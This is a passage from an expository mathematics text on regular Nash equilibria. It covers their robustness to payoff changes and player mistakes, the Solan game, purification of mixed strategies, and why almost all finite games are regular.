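So far the payoffs have been fixed. Let $u$ be the list of all payoffs and write the equations as $f(p, u) = 0$. Suppose $p^*$ is a regular equilibrium of the game $u^*$. By the implicit function theorem, there are a neighbourhood $U$ of $u^*$ and a neighbourhood $V$ of $p^*$ such that for every $u$ in $U$, the equations have exactly one solution $p(u)$ in $V$, and this solution varies smoothly with $u$. Differentiating $f(p(u), u) = 0$ with respect to the payoffs gives

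$$J\,\frac{dp}{du} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dp}{du} = -J^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}.$$

The theorem only provides a solution of the equations, and not every solution is an equilibrium. If $p^*$ does not use the strategy $k$, quasi-strictness makes the payoff gap of $k$ negative at $p^*$, and by continuity it stays negative nearby. The equation for $k$ requires the product of its probability and its gap to be zero, so the probability of $k$ must remain exactly zero. If $p^*$ uses $k$, the probability of $k$ stays positive nearby, so its gap must remain exactly zero. At $p(u)$, the strategies in the support therefore all earn the player's expected payoff and the others earn less, so $p(u)$ is an equilibrium with the same support as $p^*$.

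In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv include both parts of this argument in their definition. They call an equilibrium regular if no incentive constraint outside the support binds and the conditions of the implicit function theorem hold on the support. A completely mixed equilibrium has no unused strategies, so it meets the first condition automatically. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) shows that every nearby game also has a completely mixed equilibrium, by choosing neighbourhoods small enough that all probabilities stay positive.

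We can test the derivative formula on the coordination example. Let both players get $a$ instead of 2 if both choose A. The equations become

$$f_1 = x(1-x)\,[(1+a)y - 1] = 0, \qquad f_2 = y(1-y)\,[(1+a)x - 1] = 0.$$

At $a = 2$ and $x = y = 1/3$, the derivative of each function with respect to $a$ is $1/3 \times 2/3 \times 1/3 = 2/27$. The Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and 2/3 elsewhere, so its inverse has zeros on the diagonal and 3/2 elsewhere. The formula gives $-3/2 \times 2/27 = -1/9$ as the derivative of each probability with respect to $a$. If we raise $a$ from 2 to 2.1, the linear estimate of each probability at the new equilibrium is $1/3 - 0.1/9 \approx 0.3222$. The exact value is $1/(1+a) = 1/3.1 \approx 0.3226$.

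When the payoff from coordinating on A rises, both players choose A slightly less often in the mixed equilibrium. By the same formula, if only player 1's payoff rises to 2.1, only player 2's probability of choosing A changes. At the strict equilibrium where both choose A, the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero, and the equilibrium does not move.

One application of the theorem covers only small changes in the payoffs, but we can apply it again at the new equilibrium and continue from there. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) proves that an implicitly defined function can be extended in this way until the theorem's conditions fail at the edge of the function's domain. In the coordination example, as we lower $a$ from 2 towards 0, the mixed equilibrium $1/(1+a)$ moves from 1/3 towards 1, and its determinant, $-a^2/(1+a)^2$, rises from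 −4/9 towards 0. At $a = 0$ the mixed equilibrium merges with the one where both players choose A, and the Jacobian is singular. The players then get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, which is the one-cell game with the strategy names swapped.

### The number of equilibria near a regular game

If each equilibrium of a regular game has exactly one successor in every nearby game, the number of equilibria can change only if new ones appear elsewhere. A second compactness argument rules this out.

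Let $u^*$ be a regular game with equilibria $p^1, \dots, p^N$. The implicit function theorem gives a neighbourhood $V_k$ of each $p^k$, and we can choose these small enough that they don't overlap. Since there are finitely many of them, we can also find one neighbourhood $U$ of $u^*$ such that every game in $U$ has exactly one equilibrium in each $V_k$, and therefore at least $N$ in total.

Now suppose that games arbitrarily close to $u^*$ had an equilibrium outside all the $V_k$. Take a sequence of such games converging to $u^*$, with one such equilibrium from each. The profiles outside the open sets $V_k$ form a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a profile in that set. By continuity, the limit is an equilibrium of $u^*$, which contradicts the fact that all the equilibria of $u^*$ lie inside the $V_k$. Every game close enough to $u^*$ therefore has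 exactly $N$ equilibria. These games are regular too, because the determinants vary continuously and stay away from zero.

*Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities* (2026) uses this reasoning to construct a neighbourhood of games with a unique equilibrium. It starts with $n$ players in a cycle, each with two pure strategies. Every player except the last prefers the first strategy if the next player uses it with probability above 1/2. The last player prefers it if player 1 uses it with probability *below* 1/2. With two players, this is matching pennies. If any probability differed from 1/2, we could follow these preferences once around the cycle and reach a contradiction, so in the only equilibrium every player uses each strategy with probability 1/2. The matrix of derivatives of the indifference equations has exactly one non-zero entry, 1 or −1, in each row and column, so it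 is non-singular. All games near this one therefore also have exactly one equilibrium, and it is completely mixed.

Jansen proved in 1981 that if a bimatrix game has a unique equilibrium, then every bimatrix game close to it also has a unique equilibrium. *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (2009) points out that this result does not extend to games with three or more players.

The number of equilibria is locally constant around a regular game, so if we vary the payoffs continuously and every game along the way is regular, the number cannot change. Hence any continuous path of 2×2 games from one with a single equilibrium to one with three must pass through an irregular game.

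### An isolated equilibrium that a small change can remove

The one-cell game lies on such a path. It has exactly two equilibria, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B, so both are isolated. But every entry of the Jacobian at B is zero, so the equilibrium at B is not regular.

Suppose we change the game slightly so that both players get $d$ if both choose B. Player 1 then expects $y$ from A and $d(1-y)$ from B. With $d = 0.01$, the game has the same structure as the coordination example. Both choosing A and both choosing B are strict equilibria, and in a third, mixed equilibrium each player chooses A with probability $0.01/1.01 \approx 0.0099$. With $d = -0.01$, A is better than B whatever the other player does, so both choosing A is the only equilibrium. The irregular equilibrium therefore splits into two when $d = 0.01$ and disappears when $d = -0.01$, while the regular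 equilibrium at A stays where it is in both cases.

The equilibrium equations of the one-cell game are $x(1-x)y = 0$ and $xy(1-y) = 0$. They hold whenever $x$ or $y$ is zero, so B lies on two lines of solutions. For instance, if player 1 chooses B and player 2 mixes, both equations hold because player 2 is indifferent and player 1 uses only one strategy. This profile fails to be an equilibrium only because player 1 would rather choose A. The equilibrium at B is therefore isolated by the inequalities, which the Jacobian does not take into account.

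In *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (1981), Jansen calls an equilibrium of a bimatrix (two-player) game stable if, roughly, every nearby game has an equilibrium close to it. He proves that an isolated equilibrium of such a game is stable exactly when it is regular. So if an isolated equilibrium is irregular, some arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can remove it, as at B. He also shows that a bimatrix game with finitely many equilibria has at least one regular equilibrium, which in the one-cell game is the one at A.

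The equilibrium at B is not quasi-strict, and neither is any other isolated, irregular equilibrium of a bimatrix game. Suppose that a quasi-strict equilibrium of such a game is irregular. The matrix $M$ of the indifference equations is then singular, so it sends some nonzero step $h$ to zero. With two players the indifference equations are linear, so they hold along the whole line through the equilibrium in the direction $h$. Close to the equilibrium, the used strategies keep positive probabilities and the unused ones remain strictly worse, so every point on that part of the line is an equilibrium, and the original equilibrium is not isolated.

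With three or more players, the indifference equations contain products of probabilities. The equations hold along $h$ only to first order, and the second-order terms can still make the equilibrium isolated.

### The Solan game

E. Solan and O. N. Solan found a three-player game in which this happens. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, uses it as the main example. Imagine the players in a circle, with player 2 after player 1, player 3 after player 2, and player 1 after player 3. Each chooses a or b. A player who chooses b gets 0. The payoff from a depends on the other two:

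| Payoff from a | The player after next chooses a | The player after next chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| The next player chooses a | 1 | 3 |
| The next player chooses b | −5 | 1 |

If the other two players choose a and b with equal probability, the average payoff from a is $(1 + 3 - 5 + 1)/4 = 0$, the same as from b. So all three players mixing equally is an equilibrium.

Let the probabilities of a be $1/2 + z$ for player 1, $1/2 + x$ for player 2 and $1/2 + y$ for player 3. Player 1 then expects $4(x - y + xy)$ from a. The expressions for players 2 and 3 have the same form, so a completely mixed profile is an equilibrium exactly when

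$$x - y + xy = 0, \qquad y - z + yz = 0, \qquad z - x + zx = 0.$$

At the origin, which represents equal mixing, the matrix of derivatives with respect to $x$, $y$ and $z$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the matrix adds up to zero, so the matrix sends the step $(1, 1, 1)$ to zero and is singular. The equilibrium is therefore irregular, but it is still quasi-strict because the players use all their strategies.

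To show that it is isolated, Pahl eliminates two of the unknowns. The second equation gives $y = z/(1+z)$ and the third gives $x = z/(1-z)$. Substituting both into the first leaves

$$\frac{3z^2}{(1-z)(1+z)} = 0.$$

Since $z$ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, the denominator is positive. The only solution is $z = 0$, and then $x$ and $y$ are zero as well. The game therefore has only one completely mixed equilibrium. Any other equilibrium close enough to it would also be completely mixed, so this equilibrium is isolated.

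In every other equilibrium, at least one player uses a pure strategy, so we can find these equilibria from the table of payoffs. Suppose some player chooses a for certain. The player just before them in the circle then gets 1 or 3 from a, both better than 0, and so also chooses a for certain. By the same reasoning around the circle, everyone chooses a. If instead some player chose b for certain, the player two places before them would get 3 or 1 from a and would choose a for certain. Everyone would then choose a, which is a contradiction. When all three choose a, each gets 1 and would get 0 by switching, so this is a strict equilibrium. The game therefore has exactly two equilibria, one strict and one completely mixed.

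We can see how fragile the mixed equilibrium is by moving along the flattened direction. If all three players choose a with probability $1/2 + t$, each player's expected payoff from a is $4t^2$, which is zero to first order in $t$ and positive on both sides of the equilibrium. If we lower every player's payoff from a by 0.04, whatever the others do, indifference requires $4t^2 = 0.04$, so $t$ is 0.1 or −0.1. The mixed equilibrium splits into two, one where all players choose a with probability 0.4 and one where they all choose it with probability 0.6. If we instead raise the payoff from a by 0.04, indifference requires $4t^2 = -0.04$, which is impossible.

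This calculation covers only profiles in which all players use the same probability. To include the others, write $e$ for a quarter of the amount by which we lower the payoff from a. The first equation becomes $x - y + xy = e$, or equivalently

$$x - y = \frac{e - y^2}{1 + y},$$

and the other two change in the same way. If the payoff goes up by 0.04, $e$ is −0.01 and the right-hand side is negative. The three equations then require $x < y$, $y < z$ and $z < x$, which cannot all be true, so no completely mixed equilibrium remains. If the payoff goes down by 0.04, $e$ is 0.01. The first equation gives $x = (y + e)/(1 + y)$, which increases with $y$. The other equations give $y$ from $z$ and $z$ from $x$ by the same increasing function. If $x$ were larger than $y$, applying the function to both would show that $z$ is larger than $x$, and applying it again that $y$ is larger than $z$. This is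 again a contradiction, and so is the case of $x$ smaller than $y$. All three must therefore be equal, and 0.4 and 0.6 are the only solutions.

Neither change affects the signs of the payoffs in the table, so the argument about pure strategies still applies, and the only other equilibrium is still the one where every player chooses a. The perturbed game therefore has either three equilibria or one, like the perturbed one-cell game.

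The mixed equilibrium also moves faster than a regular one could. Lowering the payoff from a by 0.04 shifts the probabilities by 0.1, and lowering it by only 0.0004 shifts them by 0.01. The shift is proportional to the square root of the payoff change, so the shift per unit of payoff change grows without limit as the change shrinks. The derivative formula is undefined here because $J$ has no inverse. The two new equilibria are regular, since their determinants are nonzero. Up to a positive factor, the determinants are $6t + 2t^3$, which is 0.602 at $t = 0.1$ and −0.602 at $t = -0.1$. The opposite signs fit with Pahl's result that the original equilibrium has index zero.

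Some isolated equilibria with a singular Jacobian persist under all small payoff changes. In the Solan game, elimination leaves a multiple of $z^2$, whose graph touches the axis without crossing it, so a small shift can remove the root. The graph of $z^3$ is also flat at zero, but it crosses the axis and still does so after any small shift. Datta (2003) gave a construction that turns a polynomial equation in one probability into the indifference equations of a game. Pahl builds on it to show that such a triple root occurs in a three-player game where one player has two strategies and the others have three each. The completely mixed equilibrium at the root is isolated and irregular, yet every nearby game has an equilibrium close to it. More generally, if the Jacobian at an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium sends only one direction to zero, elimination reduces the indifference equations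 to a single equation in one unknown. Pahl shows that arbitrarily small payoff changes can then remove the equilibrium exactly when the root has even order.

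## What a regular equilibrium withstands

The equilibrium at Pahl's triple root survives every small change in the payoffs but is not regular, so regularity is a stronger property than survival. Game theorists have proposed several other tests of an equilibrium's robustness, some involving small changes in the payoffs and others involving mistakes by the players.

### Four tests

Wu and Jiang introduced essential equilibria in 1962. An equilibrium is essential if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. Jansen calls this property stability. *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* (Kojima, Okada and Shindoh, 1985) calls an equilibrium strongly stable if every nearby game has exactly one equilibrium close to it, and this equilibrium moves continuously with the payoffs.

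Reinhard Selten's 1975 test keeps the payoffs fixed but lets the players make mistakes. Each player chooses an intended strategy but plays every pure strategy with at least a small positive probability. An equilibrium is perfect if it is a limit of equilibria of such games as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero. Equivalently, there is at least one sequence of completely mixed profiles that converges to the equilibrium, with each player's equilibrium strategy a best reply to every profile in the sequence.

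Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, restricted the mistakes further, making costly ones much rarer than cheap ones. For a small positive number $\varepsilon$, a completely mixed profile is $\varepsilon$-proper if

$$p_i(k) \le \varepsilon\, p_i(l) \quad\text{whenever}\quad U_i(k, p_{-i}) < U_i(l, p_{-i}).$$

A proper equilibrium is a limit of $\varepsilon$-proper profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium.

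In the one-cell game, where both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise, the equilibrium where both choose B is not perfect, because A is the only best reply if the other player chooses A by mistake with any positive probability. Adding a bad third option, C, can make this equilibrium perfect. The following example is from Myerson, and Dán (2025) uses it in teaching in *Computational Game Theory*. Both players receive the number in the cell.

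| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Player 1 chooses C | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Suppose player 2 intends B but plays A with probability $\alpha$ and C with probability $\gamma$. Player 1's advantage from A over B is $\alpha - 2\gamma$. If C is at least half as likely as A, B remains a best reply, so the equilibrium in which both play B is perfect, but it is not proper. When player 1 plays B, the mistake C lowers player 2's payoff by about 7 and the mistake A lowers it by almost nothing, so Myerson's condition requires $\gamma \le \varepsilon\alpha$. For small $\varepsilon$, A is then better than B for player 1, who must play B at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as A, so no such profile is close to both playing B.

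### Why regular equilibria pass

Van Damme proved in 1981 that every regular equilibrium is essential, quasi-strict, perfect and proper. It is also strongly stable, as we saw from the implicit function theorem. In *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*, Doraszelski and Escobar (2010) use the same implications, that regular equilibria are strongly stable and strongly stable equilibria are essential, for games in which the players' choices also affect the situation they face next.

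An essential equilibrium is perfect, because a game with mistakes is an ordinary game with slightly different payoffs. Suppose each player plays the intended strategy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise draws a pure strategy from some fixed distribution. The expected payoffs for each combination of intended pure strategies define a finite game close to the original. If an equilibrium is essential, the new game has an equilibrium near it, and this remains true as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The argument works for every distribution of mistakes, whereas perfection requires only one.

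In the coordination example, suppose each player makes a mistake with probability 0.1, and a player who makes a mistake chooses A or B with equal probability. Two players who both intend A then play A with probability 0.95 each, so their expected payoff is $2 \times 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 1.8075$ instead of 2. The expected payoff is 0.9075 if both intend B and 0.1425 if they intend different actions. In the mixed equilibrium of this new game, each player intends A with probability $17/54 \approx 0.315$. Including mistakes, each player plays A with probability $0.9 \times 17/54 + 0.05 = 1/3$, the same as in the original game.

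For properness, we need to choose the mistakes more carefully. Take a regular equilibrium, and suppose first that no two unused strategies of the same player have the same payoff gap. Give each player's unused strategy with the smallest gap probability $\varepsilon^2$, the next $\varepsilon^3$, and so on. These mistakes slightly upset the ties among the used strategies, but because the matrix $M$ of the indifference equations is non-singular, we can restore the ties with a small shift in the used strategies' probabilities. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the unused strategies are still worse than the used ones, by quasi-strictness, and their order has not changed. The profile is therefore $\varepsilon$-proper, and it converges to the equilibrium as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If two unused strategies have equal gaps, which one is worse depends on the mistakes, and we need a fixed-point argument to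 find mistakes consistent with the order they produce.

### Which converses fail

An equilibrium can pass these tests without being regular. Any completely mixed equilibrium is perfect and proper, since all of a player's pure strategies give the same payoff and every term of the approximating sequence can be the equilibrium itself. This includes the mixed equilibrium of the Solan game, which disappears if every player's payoff from a rises by an arbitrarily small amount, so it is proper but not essential.

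The equilibrium at Pahl's triple root is essential but not strongly stable. A small change in the payoffs can turn the equation $z^3 = 0$ into $z^3 - 0.01z = 0$, which has the solutions 0, 0.1 and −0.1. The changed game has three equilibria close to the original one.

An equilibrium can even be strongly stable without being regular. Kojima and colleagues give a three-player game with two equilibria that are not quasi-strict, exactly one of which is strongly stable. We can see how this happens in a simpler game based on matching pennies. Players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails. Player 2 gets 1 if their choices match and −1 if they differ, and player 3 gets the opposite. Player 1 chooses In or Out. Player 1 gets 0 from Out, and In gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if player 3 chooses heads and −1 if tails. If player 1 chooses In, player 2 gets an extra 1 for choosing heads.

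Let $x$ be the probability of In, and let $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities with which players 2 and 3 choose heads. The advantages of In for player 1 and of heads for the other two are

$$D_1 = 2z - 1, \qquad D_2 = 4z - 2 + x, \qquad D_3 = 2 - 4y.$$

If $y$ were above 1/2, player 3 would choose tails, player 1 would choose Out, and player 2 would then choose tails, making $y$ equal to 0. A similar contradiction rules out $y$ below 1/2. So $y = 1/2$, and player 2 must be indifferent, which gives $z = 1/2 - x/4$. Player 1's advantage from In is then $-x/2$, so $x$ must be 0. In the only equilibrium, player 1 chooses Out and the others mix equally. In is also a best reply for player 1 but is unused, so the equilibrium is not quasi-strict and therefore not regular.

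If player 1's payoff from In changes by a small amount $a$, the advantage of In becomes $a - x/2$. If $a$ is negative, player 1 stays out. If $a$ is positive, player 1 chooses In with probability $2a$, which makes player 3 choose heads less often and restores the tie. The equilibrium is still unique and moves continuously with $a$, but its path has a kink at $a = 0$, where player 1 begins to use In. Other small payoff changes have similar effects, since the advantage of In still falls as $x$ rises. A regular equilibrium cannot have such a kink, because its support stays the same under small payoff changes.

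The table collects these examples, starting with those that fail the most tests.

| Equilibrium | Perfect | Proper | Essential | Strongly stable | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play B in the one-cell game | no | no | no | no | no |
| Both play B in Myerson's game | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Mixed equilibrium of the Solan game | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Equilibrium at Pahl's triple root | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
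| Player 1 stays out of matching pennies | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mixed equilibrium of the coordination example | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Jansen's theorem on isolated equilibria of bimatrix games implies that the examples in the fourth and fifth rows need at least three players. The game in the fifth row has no quasi-strict equilibrium. Van Damme notes that this can happen with three players, and that Norde proved in 1999 that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium.

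### Pure strategies behind a mixed equilibrium

None of the four tests addresses why players would choose the exact probabilities a mixed equilibrium requires. In the mixed equilibrium of the coordination example, A and B give a player the same expected payoff, so neither player has a reason to choose A with probability exactly 1/3. That probability keeps the other player indifferent, but neither player has any reason to care about that.

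Harsanyi answered this question in a companion paper of 1973, for which he first developed the notion of regularity. He assumed that each player's payoffs include a small random disturbance that only that player observes, and that the disturbances are independent across players. Once a player has seen the disturbance, one pure strategy is almost always strictly better than the others, so the player doesn't randomise. The other players cannot see the disturbance, so they can only assign probabilities to what the player will do. On this view, a mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty.

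This result is known as the purification theorem. Van Damme's precise version applies to a regular game with $K$ equilibria. If the disturbances are small enough, the disturbed game also has exactly $K$ equilibria, where two equilibria count as one if the players assign the same probabilities to each other's actions in both. As the disturbances go to zero, these probabilities converge to the $K$ equilibria of the original game. The players can use pure strategies in every equilibrium of the disturbed game.

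To see this in the coordination example, give each player a bonus of $e t$ for choosing A, where $e$ is a small positive number and $t$ is a private draw from the uniform distribution on $[0, 1]$. If player 2 chooses A with probability $y$, player 1 expects $2y + e t$ from A and $1 - y$ from B. Player 1 therefore chooses A if $t$ exceeds the cut-off

$$c = \frac{1 - 3y}{e}.$$

If both players use the same cut-off between 0 and 1, each chooses A with probability $y = 1 - c$. Substituting this gives $ec = 3c - 2$, and hence

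$$c = \frac{2}{3 - e}, \qquad y = \frac{1 - e}{3 - e}.$$

At $e = 0.1$ the cut-off is 0.69, and each player chooses A with probability 0.310. This probability approaches 1/3 as $e$ goes to zero. A player who draws 0.8 expects 0.701 from A and 0.690 from B, and so strictly prefers A. A player who draws 0.5 expects only 0.671 from A, and so strictly prefers B. A player is indifferent only if the draw equals the cut-off exactly, which happens with probability zero.

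If the two players' equilibrium cut-offs $c_1$ and $c_2$ are strictly between 0 and 1, they satisfy $ec_1 = 3c_2 - 2$ and $ec_2 = 3c_1 - 2$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $e(c_1 - c_2) = -3(c_1 - c_2)$, so the cut-offs are equal. For $e$ below 1, it is also an equilibrium for both players to choose A whatever they draw, or for both to choose B whatever they draw. The disturbed game therefore has three equilibria, consistent with the theorem.

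### Where regularity enters the proof

The formula for the cut-off has $e$ in the denominator, so we cannot simply set $e$ to zero. But if we multiply by $e$ and write everything in terms of the probabilities $x$ and $y$ of choosing A, the conditions become

$$3y - 1 + e(1 - x) = 0, \qquad 3x - 1 + e(1 - y) = 0.$$

At $e = 0$ these are the indifference equations of the original game. Their matrix of derivatives is non-singular, so the implicit function theorem gives exactly one solution near $x = y = 1/3$ for every small $e$. In larger games, regularity makes $M$ non-singular, so the same argument applies. Regularity also implies quasi-strictness, which means that every unused strategy has a strictly lower payoff than the strategies in use, so a sufficiently small disturbance cannot make it a best reply.

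Without regularity, this can fail. An example is the one-cell game with a bonus of $e t$ for A, where $t$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, so the bonus is a penalty half the time. Whenever $t$ is positive, A is better than B whatever the other player does. Each player therefore chooses A with probability at least 1/2, and the other expects at least $1/2 + e t$ from A. If $e$ is below 1/2, this is always positive, so both players always choose A, and no equilibrium of the disturbed game is close to both playing B.

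*A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson, 2003) replaced Harsanyi's long argument with a short topological one. The equations that define equilibrium still have a solution near a regular equilibrium after any small enough continuous change. The payoff disturbances therefore need not have a smooth density. They only need to give each player zero probability of being indifferent between two pure strategies, whatever the others do. Under these weaker assumptions, the proof shows only that the disturbed game has at least one equilibrium near the regular one.

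Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, use a different kind of private information for two-player games. Each player has a private belief about how likely the opponent is to find out the player's mixed strategy. This gives the player a reason to conceal the choice by mixing, which Harsanyi's account lacks. Reny and Robson show that, generically, every regular equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of this extended game in which almost every type of player strictly prefers their own strategy.

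A test that every regular equilibrium passes excludes nothing in almost all games, because almost all games have only regular equilibria. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical Equilibrium*, acknowledge this of their own test, which accepts an equilibrium if it is a limit of plausible behaviour by players who make errors. They defend the test by pointing to games created by designed mechanisms, such as a rule for dividing property. These games often have built-in ties, so they can be among the exceptional games in which the test does exclude equilibria. The same defence can be made for perfect and proper equilibria.

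### Robust against what?

Swenson and colleagues quote van Damme as saying that regular equilibria have "all the robustness properties that one can reasonably expect". This is fair if robustness means that a sufficiently small change of the kinds described so far leaves an equilibrium close to the old one. But the change may have to be very small. If we lower the payoff from coordinating on B from 1 to 0.001, both playing B is still a strict equilibrium and passes every test, but lowering the payoff by a further 0.002 removes this equilibrium.

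Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, stresses that the results also depend on how the disturbances arise. In a model he developed with Hans Carlsson, the players make slightly inaccurate observations of the same game, rather than receiving independent disturbances to their own payoffs. Even some strict equilibria then have no counterpart in the disturbed game.

The coordination example shows why. Let both players get $\theta$ if both choose B, where $\theta$ is 1 in the original game. Suppose $\theta$ comes from a wide range that includes negative values, and each player observes it with a tiny independent error. Each player then knows $\theta$ almost exactly but cannot be sure what the other has seen. A player who sees a clearly negative value chooses A, since B cannot give a positive payoff. A player whose observation lies just above the range in which everyone chooses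 A thinks the other's observation is lower with probability about 1/2, and so expects the other to choose A with at least that probability. A then gives an expected payoff of at least about 1, and B at most about $\theta/2$. If $\theta$ is below 2, this player chooses A as well, which extends the range. Repeating the argument extends it up to $\theta = 2$. At $\theta = 1$ both players therefore choose A, however small the errors are, even though both playing B is a regular equilibrium of the original game.

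The tests also do not measure whether players who start near an equilibrium will move towards it. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination example passes all of them, but if both players choose A with probability 0.34, slightly more than 1/3, A becomes the better reply for each. If they gradually shift towards better replies, both probabilities rise further. If we read the left-hand sides of the equilibrium equations as rates of change, a small deviation shared by both players doubles about once per unit of time. The example is a potential game, meaning that a single function, here the common payoff, captures every player's incentives. Swenson and colleagues report that in regular potential games, players who continuously adjust towards best replies end up at a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point.

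## Why almost all finite games are regular

The finiteness and robustness results hold for regular games, so their scope depends on how common regular games are. Vujić (2022), in *Geometry of the sets of Nash equilibria in mixed extensions*, points out that Wilson and Rosenmüller proved their odd count for sufficiently general games without proving that such games exist. Wilson cited Lemke and Howson's elementary argument for two players, which does not extend easily to three or more, and Rosenmüller did not discuss whether such games exist. Harsanyi filled this gap in 1973 by proving that the irregular games of any given size form a closed set of measure zero. Some steps in his proof need repair, but the theorem is correct.

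### Solving for payoffs instead of probabilities

Usually we know the payoffs and solve for the equilibrium probabilities, which involves polynomial equations when there are three or more players. Harsanyi instead chose the probabilities and most of the payoffs freely, then calculated the few remaining payoffs that make the players indifferent. This calculation is easy for any number of players because expected payoffs are linear in the payoffs.

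Take a 2×2 game. Let $a_{jk}$ and $b_{jk}$ be the payoffs of players 1 and 2 if player 1 chooses row $j$ and player 2 chooses column $k$. Suppose player 1 plays the first row with probability $p$ and player 2 plays the first column with probability $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1. Player 1 is indifferent between the rows if

$$q\,a_{11} + (1-q)\,a_{12} = q\,a_{21} + (1-q)\,a_{22},$$

and solving for $a_{21}$ gives

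$$a_{21} = a_{11} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,(a_{12} - a_{22}).$$

In the coordination example, $a_{11} = 2$, $a_{12} = 0$, $a_{22} = 1$ and $q = 1/3$. The formula gives $a_{21} = 2 + 2 \times (0 - 1) = 0$, which matches the payoff in the example. Player 2's indifference gives $b_{12}$ in the same way, with $p$ in place of $q$ and $b_{21}$ in place of $a_{12}$. Two probabilities and six payoffs therefore determine all eight payoffs of a game in which the chosen profile is an equilibrium.

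In general, we fix a support for each player and pick a reference strategy $r_i$ from player $i$'s support. For every other strategy $k$ in that support, there is one indifference equation, $D_i(k) = 0$, where $D_i(k)$ is again the advantage of $k$ over $r_i$. Consider the payoff that player $i$ gets from $k$ when all the other players use their reference strategies. It occurs in this equation and in no other, and its coefficient is

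$$c_i = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j(r_j).$$

This is positive because the reference strategies are in the supports, so we can always solve for this payoff.

If player $i$'s support has $s_i$ strategies, there are $d = \sum_i (s_i - 1)$ such equations. Harsanyi's construction takes $d$ probabilities and all but $d$ of the $nK$ payoffs, $nK$ numbers in total, and produces a game, which is also a list of $nK$ numbers. It is thus a smooth map $\rho$ between spaces of equal dimension. Every game that has an equilibrium with the given supports is a value of $\rho$. If a game has several such equilibria, each corresponds to a different point that $\rho$ maps to that game.

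For three players with two strategies each, $\rho$ takes three probabilities and 21 payoffs to a game with 24 payoffs. In the three-player coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, we can solve for player 1's payoff from B when the other two choose A. If they choose A with probabilities $y$ and $z$, the solution is

$$2 - \frac{(1-y)(1-z)}{yz}.$$

At the equilibrium probability $\sqrt{2} - 1$, the fraction equals 2 and the payoff is 0, as in the game. Calculating the payoff from the probability takes only arithmetic, while going the other way required solving a quadratic equation.

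### Where the derivative of the map is singular

The map $\rho$ copies the payoffs we chose freely, so the determinant of its derivative depends only on how the calculated payoffs change with the probabilities. Differentiating $D_i(k) = 0$ shows that each calculated payoff changes at $-1/c_i$ times the rate at which $D_i(k)$ would change if all the payoffs stayed fixed. Those rates are the entries of the matrix $M$ of the indifference equations, so

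$$\det \rho' = \det M \times \prod_i \left(-\frac{1}{c_i}\right)^{s_i - 1}.$$

The second factor is never zero. The derivative of $\rho$ is therefore singular exactly where $\det M = 0$, which is one of the two ways in which an equilibrium can be irregular. (The other is an unused best reply.)

For completely mixed equilibria of 2×2 games, the derivative of $a_{21}$ with respect to $q$ is $(a_{22} - a_{12})/q^2$, and that of $b_{12}$ with respect to $p$ is $(b_{22} - b_{21})/p^2$. Each of the two payoffs depends on only one of the probabilities, so

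$$\det \rho' = -\frac{(a_{22} - a_{12})(b_{22} - b_{21})}{p^2 q^2}.$$

In the coordination example, this is −81. Player 1's payoffs can make it zero only if $a_{12} = a_{22}$. The formula for $a_{21}$ then gives $a_{21} = a_{11}$, so player 1's two rows are identical and player 1 is indifferent whatever player 2 does. Similarly, player 2's payoffs can make it zero only if player 2's two columns are identical.

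### Sard's theorem

A critical point of a smooth map between spaces of equal dimension is a point where the derivative is singular, and a critical value is the image of a critical point. In 1942, Arthur Sard proved that the critical values of such a map form a set of measure zero. For example, the function $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ has critical points at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, with critical values −2 and 2. The equation $f(x) = c$ has three solutions if $c$ is between −2 and 2, two if $c$ is a critical value, and one otherwise.

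The theorem restricts the set of critical values, but the set of critical points can be large. For example, every point in the domain of a constant function is critical, even though the function has only one critical value.

To see why the theorem holds, we can divide a cube in an $N$-dimensional domain into about $1/\varepsilon^N$ small cubes of side $\varepsilon$. On a small cube that contains a critical point, the map is almost linear, and the image of its linear part has dimension less than $N$. The image of the small cube therefore fits into a slab whose thickness is a vanishing fraction of $\varepsilon$ and whose other sides are at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. The slab's volume is a vanishing fraction of $\varepsilon^N$, so the total volume of about $1/\varepsilon^N$ such slabs goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. The result extends to the whole domain because countably many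 cubes cover it, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero.

A game that has an equilibrium with the given supports and $\det M = 0$ is a critical value of $\rho$. By Sard's theorem, these games form a set of measure zero. A player with $K_i$ pure strategies has $2^{K_i} - 1$ possible supports, so there are finitely many combinations of supports, and the union of these sets over all combinations also has measure zero.

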